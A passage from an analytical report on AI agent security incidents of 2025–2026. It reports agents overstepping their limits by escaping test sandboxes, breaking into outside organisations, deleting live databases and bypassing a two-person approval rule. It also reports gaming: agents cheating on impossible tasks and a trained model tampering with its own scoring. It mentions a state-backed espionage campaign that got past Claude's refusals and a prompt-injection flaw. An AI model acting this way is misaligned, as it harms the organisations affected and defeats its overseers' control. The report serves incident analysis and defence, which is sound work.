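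Reporting duties can help other organisations avoid the same accident, although they won't compensate anyone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation of the New York law can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

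Both laws target the companies that build the most advanced models. The campsite company only uses one, so it would have no duty to report under either law, even if its agent deleted every booking. It might have to notify a data protection regulator, because bookings contain personal details. But if an agent destroyed a company's source code or stock records, the public might never find out unless somebody chose to write about it, as PocketOS's founder did.

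## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The incidents differ most in whether a person wanted the harm and in how much hacking skill the agent needed.

| Incident | Who wanted the harm | Hacking skill the agent needed | Autonomy | Access | Control that failed | Who detected it | Who was hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage, 2025 | A state-backed group | Moderate, with public tools | High, with a few human decisions | Credentials found during the attack | Claude's refusals | Anthropic | A handful of about 30 targets |
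| Thai finance ministry, 2026 | An unknown attacker | Low | Approval prompts switched off | Systems somebody had already broken into | Not established | Hunt.io | The ministry |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Nobody | High, including zero-days | Days alone | A package service, then leaked tokens | Sandbox; staff response to alerts | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's four test incidents, 2026 | Nobody | Low | 10 to 34 hours alone | Internet, by mistake | Isolation of the test | Anthropic, in later searches | Outside organisations |
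| AISI's test, 2026 | Nobody | Moderate, plus deception | More than a day alone | Internet, on purpose | No limit on use of the internet | A student and AISI | No known lasting harm |
| Replit, 2025 | Nobody | None | No approval step | Live database | A freeze that was only an instruction | The user | The user |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Nobody | None, but it found a token | No approval step | An overly broad token | Token limits; deletion delay | PocketOS | PocketOS and its customers |
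| GPT-5.6 Sol home folders, 2026 | Nobody | None | No approval step | The user's whole computer | No sandbox or auto-review | Users | Users |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Nobody; researchers found it | None | Low | An employee's emails and files | Injection classifier; image rules | Aim Security | No known victims |
| Binance, 2026 | Hackers, whom US agencies link to North Korea | Unknown for the AI tool | Unknown | Colleagues' computers | Unknown for the tool; a broad deployment token | Binance | Binance |

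In most cases where an agent did unwanted damage, it had first got stuck because its task was impossible, its target had disappeared, a query returned nothing or a credential didn't work. The home-folder deletions are an exception, since they look like plain mistakes.

The four-step argument does not cover what happens when an agent can't finish its task within scope. Bouke audited 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 and found six in which the agent could not have done so. In another nine, it is unclear from the public reports whether it could have. Agents carried on instead of stopping in 13 of the 22. Bouke also cites an experiment in which GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of a set of contradictory coding tasks, but on only 9 percent when it could flag a task for a person. Giving a stuck agent an acceptable way to stop may therefore prevent some incidents without changing its skill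 or access.

### Taking away one factor at a time

The cases differ in how much they depended on hacking skill. OpenAI's agents needed a zero-day to get a usable route out of the test, so much less skilled agents would probably have stayed inside it. Skill mattered much less in Anthropic's cases, where the connection was already open and basic techniques were enough. Mythos 5's malicious package took a lot of planning, but more of it went into registering accounts than into defeating security. At Replit and PocketOS, a model with no hacking skill could have deleted the same data.

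So cyber capability isn't a general requirement. An agent needs enough skill to get past whatever stands in its way, which may be nothing.

Requiring a person to approve each step helps if that person would object to a harmful step and has time to check. Someone at PocketOS who saw a command to delete a storage volume might well have refused it, though a tired person might have assumed it affected only the test system. GTG-1002's operators would have approved every step, so the requirement would only have slowed them down. In EchoLeak, Copilot had little autonomy to remove because it was only answering an employee's question. Nobody could have approved the Hugging Face agents' actions one by one, so requiring approval would in effect have cancelled the test.

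Less access would have prevented or reduced the damage in nearly every case. The Hugging Face case fits this pattern less well because OpenAI had already tried to deny its agents internet access, and they used their skill to get it. Greater capability can make up for less access, and vice versa, so a permission limit that holds against one model may not hold against its successor.

Experiments also support the idea that factors combine, though they test somewhat different factors. Missing Boundary, a study summarised by Bouke, varied whether an agent's constraints had been weakened and whether it had an unsafe action available. Agents went out of bounds in 55 percent of runs in one of the four combinations, 9 percent in another, and none in the other two. The researchers concluded that the two factors had to coincide. In a set of riskier scenarios, restoring the original constraint cut the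 rate from 62 percent to zero.

The fourth condition, that no independent control stops the agent in time, is the hardest to test. Attacks that are stopped early rarely become public incidents, so a table of incidents will always consist mostly of cases where controls failed. AISI's test comes closest to a counterexample. The agent had skill, autonomy and an open connection, but two people examined its code and the project did not accept the code.

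In every case with a known cause, somebody could have narrowed access or added a control. Most of these cases involve substantial autonomy, but only some involve hacking skill. The argument that autonomy and weak controls turn AI cyber capability into security incidents best fits the cases that involve hacking skill, particularly escapes from a test.

### Why 4 in 100,000 and 8 percent are not comparable

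Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. AISI found unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. The second rate is roughly 1,900 times the first, but that ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous AISI's test was.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted any action beyond the limits of the test, successful or not, including public messages to other agents. By Anthropic's standard, only one of AISI's ten runs might count, in which an agent briefly had access to an outsider's sandbox.

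The tasks and internet access also differed. Anthropic's total covers a large collection of tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, though usually nobody had intended to give it access. AISI used two versions of a hard challenge, gave every agent internet access, and gave some agents a prompt that made the task look impossible. AISI's overall rate also depended on which models it tested. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), and the other models did so in 1 of 79 (about 1 percent).

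Detection was also uneven. AISI reviewed all 122 runs with a mixture of software and expert reading. Anthropic's first search, of a far larger set, missed the fourth incident, which brought its total to seven affected runs. Seven among the 481 million records in its wider search is about 1.5 in 100 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the first rate. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of records, many from work unrelated to hacking, and not because Claude had become safer.

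Even two identical tests can give different rates if one lets the agent keep trying for longer. In Bouke's model, each attempt can end in success, a safe stop or an escape from scope, or the agent can try again. Suppose an attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of escape, and the agent never stops safely. The chance that it has escaped within *K* attempts is:

½ × (1 − 0.98^*K*)

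That comes to about 9 percent for 10 attempts and 43 percent for 100, even though the agent is equally careless in both tests. A useful comparison would need the same tasks, access, models, limit on attempts and definition of an incident. No two of the 2026 disclosures come close to meeting these conditions.

### What the incident registries add

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry from 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability notices, court records and news. They merged 602 candidates into 487 incident records, each with a working source and a supporting quotation. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree.

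In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action. Real harm followed in 24 percent of these, and the share rises steeply with autonomy:

| Level of autonomy | Records | Share with real harm | Share that are disclosed flaws or research demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 92% |
| Needs approval | 25 | 8% | 92% |
| Partly autonomous | 169 | 24% | 69% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 44% |

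The last column largely explains the pattern. Researchers who demonstrate a flaw usually harm nobody, and most of the records about assistants come from such demonstrations. When Kumar and colleagues used the full catalogue and gave each level the same mix of sources, the shares no longer rose steadily, but were 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent.

The registry can't settle whether autonomy is harmful. If greater autonomy causes more real accidents, records of autonomous agents will contain more accidents and fewer demonstrations, so adjusting for the mix of the two would hide part of the effect. The registry also can't show which controls work, because the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't report how the controls performed.

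*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 695 incidents in which an agent's dealings with people had gone wrong, selected from 3,754 records in two public databases. Its broad definition of agents includes chatbots and voice assistants. It classes 453 incidents as low autonomy, where the user takes part in each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent leads. Two researchers agreed closely on this coding in a test on 139 incidents.

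Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into 12 types and found every type at both low and high autonomy. Autonomy changed the form of the failure. In one low-autonomy case, an Alexa speaker played loud music at 2 am until police unplugged it. In a high-autonomy case, Amazon's Kiro agent, which had inherited an engineer's permissions, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The customers who lost the service had never used the agent and had no way to stop it. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model.

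The 65 percent share for low autonomy doesn't mean that supervised systems are more dangerous. Far more people use chatbots than agents that work alone, and the databases don't record how many people use either.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) is a search for cases of harm to businesses. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data security products and so benefits if companies worry about such harm. They collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7, and then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. The largest group of damaging cases, with 65, involved the deletion of data or code.

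Halamish and Tokarev blame the incidents on agents that put finishing the task ahead of the organisation's security, and link the growth in cases to more autonomous coding tools. They don't compare levels of autonomy, so the link is a plausible inference from the timing. Some of their counting is also imprecise, as their three main categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Their report also says that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although the company and its host had confirmed the recovery four weeks earlier. The error may come from an early news story.

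All three collections draw on public incident databases and include the Replit deletion, so they do not independently confirm one another. They also inherit mistakes from their sources. Halamish and Tokarev drew partly on trackers run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. One OECD entry, *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), shows how software can label a broad news report about agents speeding up attacks as an "incident", alongside specific events.

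### Why more reports may not mean more danger

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp increase starting in December. Estimating risk from these counts requires knowing how much work agents did in each period. If companies ran a million agent tasks one year with 10 incidents, and 10 million the next with 50, incidents would have risen fivefold while the rate per task halved. Nobody publishes a reliable total for agent use, so we can't tell from the increase whether the average task became more or less risky. If reporting stayed the same, the increase suggests that more people are being harmed.

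Reporting probably changed over time. One security researcher's website, Embrace The Red, is the largest single source for the Agent Incident Registry, accounting for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Without those 75 records, the share with real harm would rise from 24 to 31 percent. A single researcher who publishes many demonstrations can therefore make agents look less harmful in the registry.

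The disclosures of 2026 also came close together because companies started looking for incidents. Most of the events in Bouke's audit took place between April and July, and most of the disclosures came between July and September. In one case, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June, which OpenAI detected on 11 August and disclosed on 24 September. A chart by disclosure date would therefore show a late-summer wave of incidents that had mostly happened in the spring and early summer. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* rightly warned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". More disclosures have followed, but largely from companies that went back and searched for past incidents.

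Many incidents surely never become public. In the Token Security survey, about 270 of 418 organisations reported an agent-related incident within a single year. Halamish and Tokarev verified fewer cases without an attacker worldwide in almost three years. The survey used a looser definition and its sponsor had a commercial interest, but the gap is large. Studies can also miss incidents that are already recorded. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their search of two databases had skipped, and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 relevant incidents, or about a quarter of the total.

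New reporting laws will make trends even harder to interpret. The number of reported incidents may jump in 2027 because New York requires reports from large developers, even if the agents behave as they did in 2026.

### Poor security, misaligned models or rising capability

People who blame poor security practice can point out that most of these incidents would have been easy to prevent. Bouke found that in 19 of 22 incidents, a supposedly isolated environment had open internet access. That count slightly overstates the support for this explanation, because it includes the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI (2026) had given its agents no direct connection. But Anthropic's cases fit the explanation well. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had moved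 about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work before the July disclosures, but in that work it overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this an "evaluation supply chain" problem, because one company had built all four tests.

Models behaved very differently under the same conditions in AISI's test, and poor security can't explain that. In Anthropic's simulated test with no permitted solution, Sonnet 5 did something severely harmful in 12 percent of runs, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. Something about the models themselves must matter. "Misalignment" is a reasonable name for it, if the word means recklessness in carrying out a task and not a secret plan.

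The best evidence that training can cause this kind of misbehavior comes from an experiment by Anthropic. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could score well by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The model misbehaved less before this training. Since only the training had changed, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between two different products.

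The experiment shows that cheating in training can produce such behaviour, but it does not show how much such cheating contributed in 2026. The researchers deliberately used a high concentration of flawed environments, and another AI model simulated all the results of the agent's actions. Ordinary training also contains such flaws. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for cheating, broken tasks or misconfiguration.

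Rising capability best explains the timing. AISI's open internet access and OpenAI's sandbox had both seemed safe enough until the models outgrew them.

Greater capability doesn't by itself make a model more likely to attack. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm far less often than Mythos 5. Capability also doesn't help explain a deleted database.

Poor security is the most useful explanation for someone deciding what to fix first, because better isolation or narrower permissions would have prevented or reduced the damage in almost every case. This will become less true as models get better at finding unknown flaws, because fewer environments will be able to contain them and security will depend more on whether a model tries to escape.

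### Whether the disclosures are marketing

A developer that reports its model hacked a company is also advertising how capable the model is. Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* said it was hard not to be cynical about Anthropic's July report. Its analyst Esteban Kolsky thought Anthropic was measuring its talent against OpenAI's. The article also said the report hinted that customers should buy the latest model, because it was the one that had stopped.

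The criticism of how Anthropic presented its incidents was fair. Its July report listed ways they differed from OpenAI's, and nearly all of those differences made Anthropic look better. The report also cited the newest model's decision to stop as a reason for "cautious optimism," but the model seldom stopped when Anthropic later replayed that moment.

Marketing is a weak explanation for the incidents themselves. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and went to the police before anybody knew it came from OpenAI. In its September report, Anthropic withdrew its most reassuring claim, disclosed an incident that its first search had missed, and described its own model as reckless. The incidents also exposed the companies to lawsuits and delayed their work.

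Marketing is more likely to affect what a company emphasises or leaves out. Readers can trust an admission against the company's interest more than a comparison with a rival, and can trust either more when a victim or an outside investigator has separate records. A company can also benefit from saying nothing, and Google did not publicly mention Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper reported them.
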